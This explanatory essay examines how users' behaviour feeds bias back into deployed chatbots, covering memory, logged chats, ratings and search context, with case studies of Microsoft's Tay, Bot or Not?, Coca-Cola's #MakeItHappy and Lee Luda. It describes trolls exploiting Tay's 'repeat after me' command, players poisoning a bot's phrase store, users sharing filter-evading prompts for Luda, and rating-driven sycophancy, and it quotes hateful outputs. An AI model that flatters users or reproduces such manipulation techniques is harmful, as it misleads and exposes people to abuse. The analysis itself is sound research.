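# How users reinforce bias in deployed AI systems

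## How users' behaviour gets back into an AI system

AI systems that talk with the public can become more biased after their release because of how people use them. Bias here means a systematic lean in a system's outputs against a social group, toward a political side, or toward agreeing with the user. The company that runs a chatbot may feed users' messages, clicks, ratings and online posts back into it. Some users, known as trolls, exploit this by deliberately feeding the system offensive text or false ratings, often for fun. In the best-known case, trolls on Twitter turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive within a day of its launch in 2016. Many more people influence a system unintentionally, for instance by giving a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them.

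A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs shape what users do, and what users do then changes the system's later outputs. Such a loop could enlarge a small bias with each round. Whether it does so in a given product depends on details such as what data the company stores and when it retrains the system.

Bias also has to be measured against something. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) treat it as deviation from a reference standard, such as the make-up of a dataset, the usual practice in a field or a social norm. They note that what looks like bias in one setting may be intended behaviour in another. To find out whether users made a system more biased, the most convenient reference is the system's own behaviour at launch. People are unlikely to agree soon on what a politically neutral chatbot would say, but this comparison only requires them to agree on which direction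 they are measuring.

### How companies train, release and update a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, which consists of code and a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates how training sets these weights by having the model complete a sentence such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are mostly random, but the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time, and over millions of sentences the model gets better at predicting the likely next word. Companies call this long first stage pre-training. It largely uses public text from the internet, including posts on public forums, so the public influences a model's habits before anyone has chatted with it.

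The next stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then it applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal can track whether a response is correct, safe or liked by users. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's judgements to predict the score of any response.

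Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new version through sets of test questions and safety checks, has staff chat with it, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the old version. During the test, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Users' reactions can therefore influence both the model itself and OpenAI's decision to release it.

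After release, the model's weights stay fixed while it answers users, however long the conversation. The context can change. This is the text the model reads when it answers: earlier messages in the conversation, any web pages or posts found by a search, stored notes about the user, and the company's standing instructions (the system prompt). A different context can produce a completely different answer. The same question can also get different answers on different tries because the model chooses partly by chance among several plausible next words.

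A model's weights change only when the company trains a new version and swaps it in, which can happen often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. A chatbot that seems to change gradually is a series of fixed models under one name, each working with a context that keeps changing.

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour after public release, whereas elicitation is getting a system to produce something it could already produce, without changing the system. Some companies offer elicitation as a feature. xAI (2025), the maker of the chatbot Grok, tells users that they can instruct Grok to be "unhinged" and may then get objectionable and offensive replies. Someone who does this and posts a screenshot has not made Grok any worse for the next person. Drift does not always come from users. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour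 by editing the system prompt, without any training.

### Four routes from users to the system

Users' behaviour gets back into a system most quickly when the system saves what they write and reuses it in later replies, without any training in between. Microsoft's Copilot remembers details and preferences from a person's conversations, and Google's Gemini can do much the same with past chats. These memories belong to one account, so a user who fills a memory with slurs mostly affects their own assistant. If a system saved remarks from anybody and reused them with everybody, a few determined people could affect the replies all its users receive. Even private memories may have some effect on bias. OpenAI reports cases in which memory worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, though the company has no evidence of a broad increase.

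Logged conversations take longer to affect a system, because a company first keeps records of chats, filters them, and then trains a later model on what remains. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study by King, Klyman and colleagues of six American developers' privacy policies, attributes this practice to the companies' eagerness for new sources of high-quality training data. The logs contain the model's answers as well as the users' messages. The social network X, for example, lists users' "interactions, inputs and results" with Grok among its training material, and the results are Grok's answers. A later model can therefore learn from an earlier model's output, including any bias in it. Filters help, but a filter that catches slurs will have much more trouble detecting a slight political tilt spread over thousands of polite answers. Human reviewers can also change what the next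 model learns. At Google, reviewers judge a sample of Gemini's responses and suggest better ones, and where the company trains on those suggestions, the next model learns some of the reviewers' preferences.

Ratings carry far less information than conversations but may influence a model more. A thumbs-up does not show whether the user found the answer true, useful or merely pleasant. Yet a company can turn it into a reward signal, and training then favours whatever tends to earn it, including kinds of response that no user wrote or asked for. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives learning from pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of how its models improve. OpenAI added the same sort of data to ChatGPT's reward signals in the spring of 2025, and the consequences led it to withdraw the update.

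The last route is through the context alone, without changing the model's weights. Grok can search public posts on X and the wider web before it answers a question, so a person who has never opened Grok can affect its answers by posting. Stored memories also work through the context, but the chatbot's own system keeps them, whereas a post sits on somebody else's website, where the chatbot may or may not find it again.

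### Which companies train on conversations and ratings

Logs and ratings feed back into a system only if the company trains on them, and most large companies reserve the right to do so. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, ChatGPT's training setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but users can switch it off. The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, found that X uses its members' posts to train Grok by default and has offered an opt-out since July 2024. The same setting now covers chats with Grok on X. On Grok's separate app and website, xAI gives logged-in users a similar switch, but in some regions people who use Grok without an account cannot opt out.

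Google uses Gemini chats to help train its generative models while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In March 2025, when the setting was called Gemini Apps Activity, it was on by default for adults. Google does not train on recordings of spoken conversations unless the user chooses to allow it, but it does use the transcripts.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from September 2025 the company could train on chats unless users opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the same change as a new choice, which new users make when they sign up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Both descriptions seem fair. A default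 matters less when everyone has to respond to the question, but it still matters because people do click through without considering it.

Meta has offered users less choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta could train on messages sent to Meta AI and that users outside Brazil and Europe could not opt out, though Meta promised not to train on conversations they deleted. In 2026, Meta still tells people who chat with businesses through its AI that it may use their messages and feedback to improve AI at Meta.

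It has become unclear whether Microsoft trains its AI models on Copilot users' conversations. In its older Copilot app, Microsoft trained on the conversations of signed-in adults unless they opted out, and excluded users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. A new version of the app arrived on 18 August 2026, and the privacy controls Microsoft lists for it cover memory, chat history, web search and advertising, but not training. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares successive versions of companies' terms, found that Microsoft's September privacy statement also no longer included the sentence about training AI models on Copilot data unless the user opts out. Microsoft may have stopped training on these chats, or it may only have stopped offering the choice, since the statement still allows it to use conversation data to "improve" Copilot.

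Most chatbot providers handle rated conversations differently from unrated ones. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. X and xAI make the same exception for Grok. Google collects up to 24 hours of a user's recent chats along with the feedback. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. The training data therefore excludes people who opt out and never rate anything, but may still include people who opt out and rate conversations. The two groups probably have different tastes.

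A policy that permits training on users' chats does not show how much of a given model came from those chats, or how heavily users' ratings weighed in its training. It does give some idea of how long the effects last. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, if a Claude user withdraws consent, the company will not use new chats for future training, but the user's earlier data stays in models already trained.

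### Telling a changed system from a provoked one

Screenshots of a chatbot being vile are easy to produce and prove rather little. To show that users reinforced a bias, an investigator has to answer three questions:

1. Did user input change the system?
2. Did the change outlast the conversation?
3. Did the changed output bring in more input of the same kind?

If the system itself has not changed, the case is one of elicitation. "System" here includes the memory and other machinery around the model, because a chatbot can behave differently even when its weights stay the same. The best evidence of a change would come from asking the chatbot the same neutral questions from a new account before and after the suspected influence, many times each, because its answers vary by chance. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a chatbot that turns hostile in the week trolls discover it may have done so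 because the company rewrote its system prompt that week.

The second question separates a bad conversation from a bad product, and the answer depends a good deal on the route.

| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | How a loop could form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | The system's memory | Until someone deletes it | Replies based on the memory invite more remarks of the same sort, which the system also stores |
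| Logged conversations | The next model's weights | As long as that model is in use, and longer if its successors train on the same logs | The new model's replies go into the next batch of logs |
| Ratings | The next model's weights | As above | The new model gives more of the responses that users approve of, and these collect more approvals |
| Text read as context | The answer at hand | Until the text leaves the context, though a search may find it again | People repeat the answer online, where the chatbot later finds it |

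The third question determines whether there is a loop, and it is the hardest to answer because it requires following the users as well as the machine. If a company trains a model once on skewed ratings, the new model is more biased than the previous one and stays that way until the company replaces it, but nothing makes the bias keep growing. In amplification, the bias increases from one round of the loop to the next, beyond its starting level. As the last row of the table suggests, this could in principle happen without any training.

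### A worked example of amplification

Some simple arithmetic shows how little it takes. The figures are illustrative and describe no real product.

Imagine a chatbot that gives a biased response 10% of the time. Call that share *b*. Users give a thumbs-up to 6% of the biased responses and to 4% of the others, and the company trains its next model to copy the responses that got one. Out of 10,000 responses, 1,000 are biased and earn 60 approvals, while the other 9,000 earn 360. The next model thus learns from 420 responses, of which 60 are biased, and 60 out of 420 is 14.3%. In general the new share is

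*b*′ = 0.06*b* / (0.06*b* + 0.04(1 − *b*)).

Each round multiplies the odds, the ratio of biased responses to other responses, by 0.06/0.04, which is 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 6, then 1 to 4, then 3 to 8. The biased share of all responses therefore rises from 10% to 14.3%, then 20%, then 27.3%.

None of the users in this example are trolls, and most never press the button. In the first round, six out of seven approvals go to unbiased responses. Users' tastes stay the same throughout, but the chatbot gives them more and more biased responses to approve of. Only the ratio between the approval rates matters, so rates of 60% and 40% would produce exactly the same growth. Nothing in the formula stops that growth. After five rounds, the number of major updates GPT-4o had in about a year, *b* would be 46%, and after ten it would be more than 86%.

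Now let the company change one thing. Half of each round's training data still consists of approved responses, but the other half is fresh material from outside the loop, and 10% of that is biased. The new share is then the average of the two halves:

*b*′ = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.06*b* / (0.06*b* + 0.04(1 − *b*)).

This time *b* rises from 10% to 12.1%, 13.6% and 14.5%, in smaller and smaller steps, and settles near 16%. The approved half of the data is always more biased than the model that produced it, by 4.3 percentage points when *b* is 10% and by 6.3 points when *b* is about 16%. The fresh half stays at 10% however biased the model gets, so it matches the model at the start and falls one point further below it for every point that *b* gains. At 16.3%, the fresh half is 6.3 points below the model and the approved half is 6.3 points above it, so the two cancel out and the next model is as biased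 as the last. (Setting *b*′ equal to *b* turns the formula into 0.5*b*² + 0.225*b* − 0.05 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.163.) A chatbot that started at 20% would drift down toward the same level.

Real training has more checks on bias than this calculation includes, since companies combine ratings with other reward signals, some of which may penalise the responses users favour. The effect of each check depends on its share of the training. In the calculation, if fresh material makes up half of the data, the bias still ends up more than one and a half times as common as it was at launch. If fresh material makes up a tenth, the bias settles at about 74%.

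## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: users set out to make a chatbot offensive

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after trolls had got it to praise Hitler, deny the Holocaust and call for genocide. Tay is a weaker example than its fame suggests of users making an AI system more biased, because nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the trolls changed the system or only prompted offensive replies.

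### XiaoIce and the plan for Tay

Tay grew out of the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft launched in China in May 2014 as a companion rather than an assistant. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the version released in August 2015 had 20 million active users.

Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce chose replies from a database of message-reply pairs, which Microsoft first collected from social networks and forums and later also from XiaoIce's own chats. When a user wrote something, the system searched for similar messages, ranked up to 400 possible replies and sent the best one. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations, so text from one person's chat could turn up in a stranger's. Microsoft removed pairs that had inappropriate content or did not suit XiaoIce's cheerful persona. Tay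 may have worked in a similar way, but Microsoft never published a comparable description of it.

Most of what Microsoft published about Tay was marketing. On its website, quoted by Snopes (2016), the company described Tay as a way to "conduct research on conversational understanding", said it was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, and promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft had trained the chatbot on anonymised public data and added material from improvisational comedians, according to a launch-day report in Fortune (2016).

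Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by its head of research, Peter Lee, says that before the launch the company built in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with varied groups of people, and stress-tested the chatbot. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". That is a sensible aim for a companion, but someone testing whether a chatbot is pleasant will behave very differently from someone trying to make it endorse genocide. Lee did say that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse.

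Tay ran on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its replies on Twitter were public, so a user who provoked a vile answer immediately had an audience for it.

### The campaign on 4chan and Twitter

According to a 2019 report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. 4chan is an anonymous message board with a long history of trolling. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* found that people from a second board, 8chan, also took part. Others joined in after seeing on Twitter that Tay would tweet almost anything.

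The resulting tweets included approval of Hitler, a wish that feminists would die, and a call for genocide that used slurs for Black and Jewish people. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a playful caption, so users sent it photographs of Hitler.

MIT Technology Review counted over 50,000 followers and more than 96,000 tweets for Tay, or about 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets before it suspended the account. The press coverage quotes individual tweets but doesn't count the offensive ones, so their share of the total is unknown and may well have been small.

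Most contemporary reports said the users were amusing themselves. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) called them "pranksters", and the 4chan threads fit that description, with users sharing Tay's replies and laughing at them. The threads were on /pol/, a board for people who enjoy causing offence, where it is hard to tell a joke from a conviction. Some of the activity had a more specific target. One user got Tay to insult the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom supporters of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world, had been attacking since 2014. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) quoted Quinn's response: "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me."

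### Did Tay learn the language or only repeat it?

The popular explanation is that Tay learned from the trolls, storing their language or adjusting to it, and then used that language with people who hadn't asked for it. The rival explanation is elicitation, which leaves the system unchanged. Tay had a function that repeated a user's words on request, and trolls typed "repeat after me" followed by whatever they wanted to see on a Microsoft account.

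Many of the exchanges directly show users telling Tay to repeat their words. In one reproduced by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such matters. The user then used the command "repeat after me," and Tay made the remark. Many of the most glaring examples followed the same pattern, and The Washington Post also traced many of the worst tweets to the "repeat after me" function.

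The timing on 4chan also supports this. The first thread about Tay opened at 11 a.m., and for nearly six hours its users goaded the chatbot mostly at random, with little success. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and within five minutes somebody had posted instructions on the board. A blogger who examined the tweets that week first assumed that phrases inserted this way had entered Tay's vocabulary, but looked for later tweets that reused them and found none. Most commentators checked less than this, though the search was not exhaustive because Microsoft was deleting tweets by then.

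Much of the case that Tay learned offensive language from users rests on what Microsoft had said about its product. Reason (2016), for instance, quoted a developer's remark that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, and concluded that it must have drawn on racist remarks when replying to others. That doesn't quite follow, because a chatbot that remembers each user separately also gets "smarter" with use, without carrying one user's language over to another. Fortune's launch-day report said that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, and the promise on Microsoft's website ended with "more personalized for you". CNNMoney (2016), however, described Tay as essentially one central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it. If that is accurate, what Tay learned from one user could have affected its replies to the rest.

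Tay also gave offensive replies when nobody had told it to repeat anything, and these are better evidence of learning because echoing cannot explain them. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

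Learning from trolls is only one possible cause of a chatbot's offensive replies. Tay's training data came from the public internet, which contained plenty about Hitler before March 2016, and the reply about Gervais looks like the output of a program that joins related words without understanding the result. A chatbot can also be prejudiced from its first day, as the Korean chatbot Lee Luda later was. CNNMoney reported that some users had found a way to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, which requires only a tendency to agree. Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. The Washington Post found two completely different ones about Caitlyn Jenner, a celebrity who had recently come out as transgender. Such contradictory replies are poor evidence of a systematic bias, whatever produced them.

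Showing that Tay learned from users would require finding a phrase it did not use at launch, tracing the phrase to particular users, and then seeing it appear in replies to people who had not used it. Tay was online for less than a day, and nobody seems to have tried this. Its replies about Gamergate come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Early on, after a sustained effort by Gamergate's supporters, Tay answered one of them with "i think i do". Later it answered questions on the subject with a couple of nearly identical replies that condemned Gamergate and declared all genders equal. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, Microsoft made the clearest change in Tay's behaviour that day, and it did so to counter the trolls.

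Microsoft could have clarified whether Tay's offensive tweets came from gradual learning or a repeat function, but it did not. Its first statement, which Snopes printed, suggested learning by saying that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On Thursday, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement that appears in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. By Friday, Lee was writing of an attack that "exploited a vulnerability" and of a "critical oversight", but he explained neither. The company also declined to explain how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to WBOI (2016), a public radio station in Indiana. "Vulnerability" fits a repeat function better than gradual learning, but the word is too vague to be strong evidence.

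Later papers often treat the question as settled. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, a study of how users can plant false information in a chatbot's memory, describes Tay's users as bombarding it with "poison that was subsequently learned and relayed back to other users". *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) combines the two explanations, stating that Tay parroted users' phrases and also added them to its vocabulary. Either could be right, but neither adds evidence from 2016. The record indicates that echoing produced much of the worst output and that learning may have produced some of the rest. If Tay did learn, it probably stored text, because 16 hours left little time to train and deploy new models.

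BuzzFeed News described how the trouble "quickly snowballed" once people noticed that Tay would tweet pretty much anything. Offensive tweets attracted new trolls, who got Tay to post more of them. This feedback loop could make the account worse by the hour even if the software learned nothing, because more people were typing "repeat after me".

### Two precedents: "Bot or Not?" and Coca-Cola

A bot in a much smaller project had already learned from trolls. In 2014 the programmer Anthony Garvan released "Bot or Not?", an online game that asked players to guess whether their randomly assigned partner was another player or a bot. The bot built its replies from phrases that earlier players had typed. The game went viral on Reddit, and after the excitement died down, Garvan tried it himself. He typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racial slur.

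Garvan then learned what had happened by reading comments about the game. He explained it in an essay that week, which the Washington Post summarised in an article republished by NDTV. Some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse what people told it, and "a handful of people spammed the bot with tons of racist messages".

Unlike with Tay, there is evidence that players' input changed this game and that the change outlasted their conversations. The game added their messages to its store of phrases, and could then answer someone else's innocent greeting with a slur. It is less clear whether players who received slurs replied with more of them, so the game may not have amplified anything. Even so, the persistence was harmful because a handful of people could decide how the bot greeted everyone. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game to mildly tease anyone who tried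 to put them back, which at least partly solved the problem.

A Coca-Cola campaign had already shown in 2015 that users could make an automated account offensive by getting it to repeat their words. The #MakeItHappy system didn't learn from users, but it automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text characters and republished them on the company's account. A Gawker employee noticed that this could make Coca-Cola tweet a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot to feed the system lines from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published several before the company ended the campaign.

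### Users or designers

Many people concluded that the internet had made Tay racist. The BBC's *Tay* attributed this to "nurture, not nature" and added that the episode confirmed how cruel people online can be. This is true in that Tay would not have called for genocide that Wednesday if nobody had set out to make it do so.

The main counter-argument is that hostile users are normal on the public internet, and a company that launches a chatbot there has to design for them. Caroline Sinders, a designer and researcher quoted in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, argued that a bot has a "design flaw" if people can teach it racism. Quinn similarly argued that designers in 2016 ought to ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. Fortune (2016) reported the day after the launch that Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, had suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies,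 and human moderation for the first few days.

Moderators could not have reviewed 100 tweets a minute before they were posted, so Microsoft would have had to slow Tay down or admit fewer users. A blacklist would have been easier to implement and would have helped whichever explanation is right. If it had included "Hitler", Tay could not have repeated praise of him by name or mentioned him in an answer about Ricky Gervais. But it would not have caught the Holocaust reply, because "it was made up" contains no offensive word. To block that, a filter would have to check the answer together with the question.

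Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and the chatbot gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. The designers evidently expected users to raise a painful case of racism in American news, but not Hitler. Letting Tay repeat any text on a public corporate account was even harder to excuse a year after Coca-Cola's campaign.

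Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan, and BuzzFeed News noted that the company "never saw anything like this". This comparison is the best argument for blaming Tay's users, but it cannot separate differences in user behavior from the effects of filtering and censorship. XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot, drew its replies from a store that Microsoft filtered for content and persona, at least by the time Zhou and colleagues described it, and it operated on a heavily censored internet.

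New America takes a position between the two, calling Tay a mirror whose design heavily shaped what it reflected. That description is fair, but it divides the responsibility too evenly. The trolls were responsible for the content of the tweets, but the repeat function and the gaps in the filters made it easy for a few people to put that content on Microsoft's account, and only Microsoft could have fixed either. Lee conceded as much in his apology when he referred to an oversight, although he also called the challenges "just as much social as they are technical".

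### What Microsoft changed: from Tay to Zo

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the account back online during testing, and Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. It then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down and never relaunched it.

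Tay's successor, Zo, launched in December 2016 on Kik, where conversations were less public than on Twitter. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) list Zo as the American member of the XiaoIce family. They write that such a social chatbot should learn to filter out inappropriate content that users share, and should keep learning from user feedback. Microsoft therefore still wanted its chatbots to learn from the public, but with a filter in between. Zhou and colleagues describe another safeguard in XiaoIce, a human-written reply that the system can use in place of an improper one. Neither paper shows that Microsoft introduced these measures because of Tay, and XiaoIce may have had some of them before Tay.

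Zo also avoided some subjects, including politics and religion. A reader commenting on *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student case study, noted that Zo had "a limited range of discussion" and wondered whether that made sense for a social chatbot. Avoiding these subjects gives trolls fewer ways to elicit offensive replies, but it also means refusing harmless conversations, and it did not always work. In a chat about healthcare, Zo told a journalist that the Quran was violent.

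## Lee Luda, 2020–2021: prejudice that was there before the users

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female college student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks. Some of them posted screenshots of hateful replies. Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*, which uses another spelling of the chatbot's name, lists several. The chatbot called lesbians "disgusting" and "creepy" and said that Black people looked creepy. When a user asked "What if someone is disabled?", it answered that they had no choice but to die. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January 2021.

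Luda's replies were sentences that people other than its users had written in private messages, and Scatter Lab apparently had not yet trained the chatbot on anything its users said. Many reports compared Luda with Microsoft's Tay and said that users had trained it to hate, but the evidence for this is even weaker than in Tay's case.

### Where Luda's replies came from

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Science of Love users submitted their chats with a partner to find out how much affection the messages showed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's models on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people. Scatter Lab had also put about 100 million messages from women in their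 twenties into a database, from which Luda selected its replies.

*이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a survey of the chatbot's technology, describes how Luda chose its replies. An early prototype followed the design of XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. In the 2020 version, a language model read up to ten recent turns of the conversation, the system searched the database for sentences that might come next, and another component ranked the candidates and chose the reply. Scatter Lab tuned the ranking with examples that people had labelled for how sensible and specific a reply was, but a hateful reply can be both sensible and specific. The company also removed duplicates, poor-quality sentences and any that didn't suit Luda's persona.

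This design makes it hard to say where the prejudice came from. The database held separate sentences without the conversations around them, according to a company statement in The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot*. The person who first typed that something looked creepy may have been describing a doll, but the sentence became racist when Luda's software chose it as the best answer to a question about Black people. The software may have chosen it because the couples whose messages trained it often expressed that prejudice, or only because a strong reaction fits many questions. In either case, Luda could have given the answer without learning anything from its users.

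Stored sentences with no context were also hard to filter. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said in an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021) that the company ran a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people and banned Luda from using the biased and violent words it found in the conversations. He conceded that this was insufficient, since 820,000 people eventually talked to Luda, about 400 times as many as in the pilot. A longer list would have helped only up to a point, because whether a sentence is discriminatory can depend on what came before it. Kim's example was "I don't like that person". Deleting every such sentence would also have stopped Luda from expressing harmless dislikes.

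### Did users train Luda to hate?

The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) makes the fullest claim that users taught Luda prejudice. It reports that a "personalization element" let users train Luda, and that they were training it to spew hate speech against women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people. Other reports of "training" are about sex. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) describes users who had sexually explicit conversations with Luda and then explained online how they had trained it. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh) traces the public controversy to a 30 December post on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, and says that several such communities shared guides to turning Luda into a "sex slave".

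Kim gave a different account on the company's blog on 8 January. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) quotes him as saying that Luda would "not immediately apply the conversation with the users to its learning system". He planned to train Luda on hostile messages, with signals marking what was acceptable and what wasn't, and expected to apply the first results in the first quarter of the year. Scatter Lab took Luda offline on 11 January. If Kim described the schedule correctly, users' messages had probably not changed the weights of Luda's models by then.

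Kim was defending his product, and his company's statements at the time were not always reliable. When Scatter Lab suspended Luda, it said it had already removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data, but the regulator found that it had trained the models without deleting or encrypting such details. The regulator's findings do support Kim on where Luda's replies came from. Jo's account of the findings in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* traces the replies to KakaoTalk messages from the two older apps and doesn't mention Luda's own chats as a source. Scatter Lab could have added users' remarks to the database without any training, much as XiaoIce reused its past conversations, but there is no evidence that it did.

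Users did have considerable influence within a conversation. Luda selected replies that suited the preceding turns, so several messages of insults or sexual role-play made similar replies more likely. The user could easily have felt that they were teaching Luda, but the effect would have faded as those messages dropped out of the model's ten-turn context.

It is less clear whether Luda also kept a longer memory of each user. Oh writes that it remembered details from earlier conversations, and The Diplomat's "personalization element" may refer to the same thing, but neither explains the mechanism. Bu reports that some users said Luda mimicked a similar tone when they told it an ex-lover's pet name. If this happened, context alone might explain it, because an unusual pet name could steer the search toward messages written in that style. Any such memory would have mainly affected that one user.

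Users could get hateful remarks out of Luda without any of this, just by asking what it thought of a group. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined chats that users had posted online. In some of them, Luda brought up controversial content first, although the user wasn't testing it, and these users told the forum they were astonished. The paper doesn't count such cases, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Luda was only as nasty as the person talking to it.

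Nobody seems to have asked Luda the same questions at launch and again in January. Scatter Lab says it has since erased the databases and conversations it collected for Luda, so it is too late to make that comparison. The available evidence suggests that users elicited prejudice that was already there. The case for this is stronger than with Tay, because the regulator identified where Luda's sentences came from and nobody has shown how one user's words could have reached another user's chat. Luda therefore appears to fail the first part of the three-part test, which asks whether user input changed the system.

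The users did most of the learning. Cho and colleagues describe people who found wordings that avoided explicit terms but still drew a sexual response, which the safety system failed to catch. Guides circulated, so a trick that one person discovered could work for thousands, much as Tay's repeat command did. Users probably did cause one lasting change, but it made Luda less offensive. Bu reports in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that Scatter Lab said it had dealt with the hateful expressions already reported and was adding newly discovered ones to its filters.

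### What 639 screenshots reveal about the users

Cho and colleagues wrote two papers about the same set of screenshots from the "Lee Luda Gallery", a fan forum on the Korean site DC Inside. They took posts from 1 to 8 January 2021, discarded images that did not show a proper two-sided conversation, and kept 639. They also kept the users' titles, which were often the only clue to what the users really thought.

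The paper on gaming sorts the posts by type of conversation and by what the user was trying to test. Friendly or romantic chats made up 42% of the sample, while hate speech, controversial social issues, sexual perversion and harassment together made up 23%. The researchers found no test at all in 49% of the posts. The rest divide as follows:

| What the user was testing | Share of posts |
|---|---|
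| Technical ability, such as coping with typos or remembering the chat | 18% |
| Views on controversial social issues | 11% |
| "Dating sim or taming", such as making Luda submissive | 10% |
| Response to hate speech or sexual harassment | 8% |
| Whether Luda would reveal private information | 3% |

About one post in five tried to get Luda to talk about hate speech, harassment or controversial issues. That is a large minority for a fan forum.

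The other paper, *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), examines whether users were sincere. The researchers coded what each user revealed in the chat as objective information, a positive opinion or feeling, a negative one, or nothing. They then compared the user's attitude in the chat with the attitude in the title of the post. They called a post "double-faced" if the user was friendly to Luda but the title was negative or mocking, and put 104 posts (16%) in this category. Another 8% were sincerely positive and 13% sincerely negative. In 10% the user was mainly surprised by Luda, and in the remaining 54% the researchers couldn't tell.

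Some of the double-faced users had told Luda nothing about themselves, and their chats usually contained malicious questions about sexism and social issues. This group is the study's closest measure of people who provoked a chatbot for fun. The three coders agreed least on this category, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.452, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mockery in a short forum title is easy to misread, and the researchers could not ask the users what they meant.

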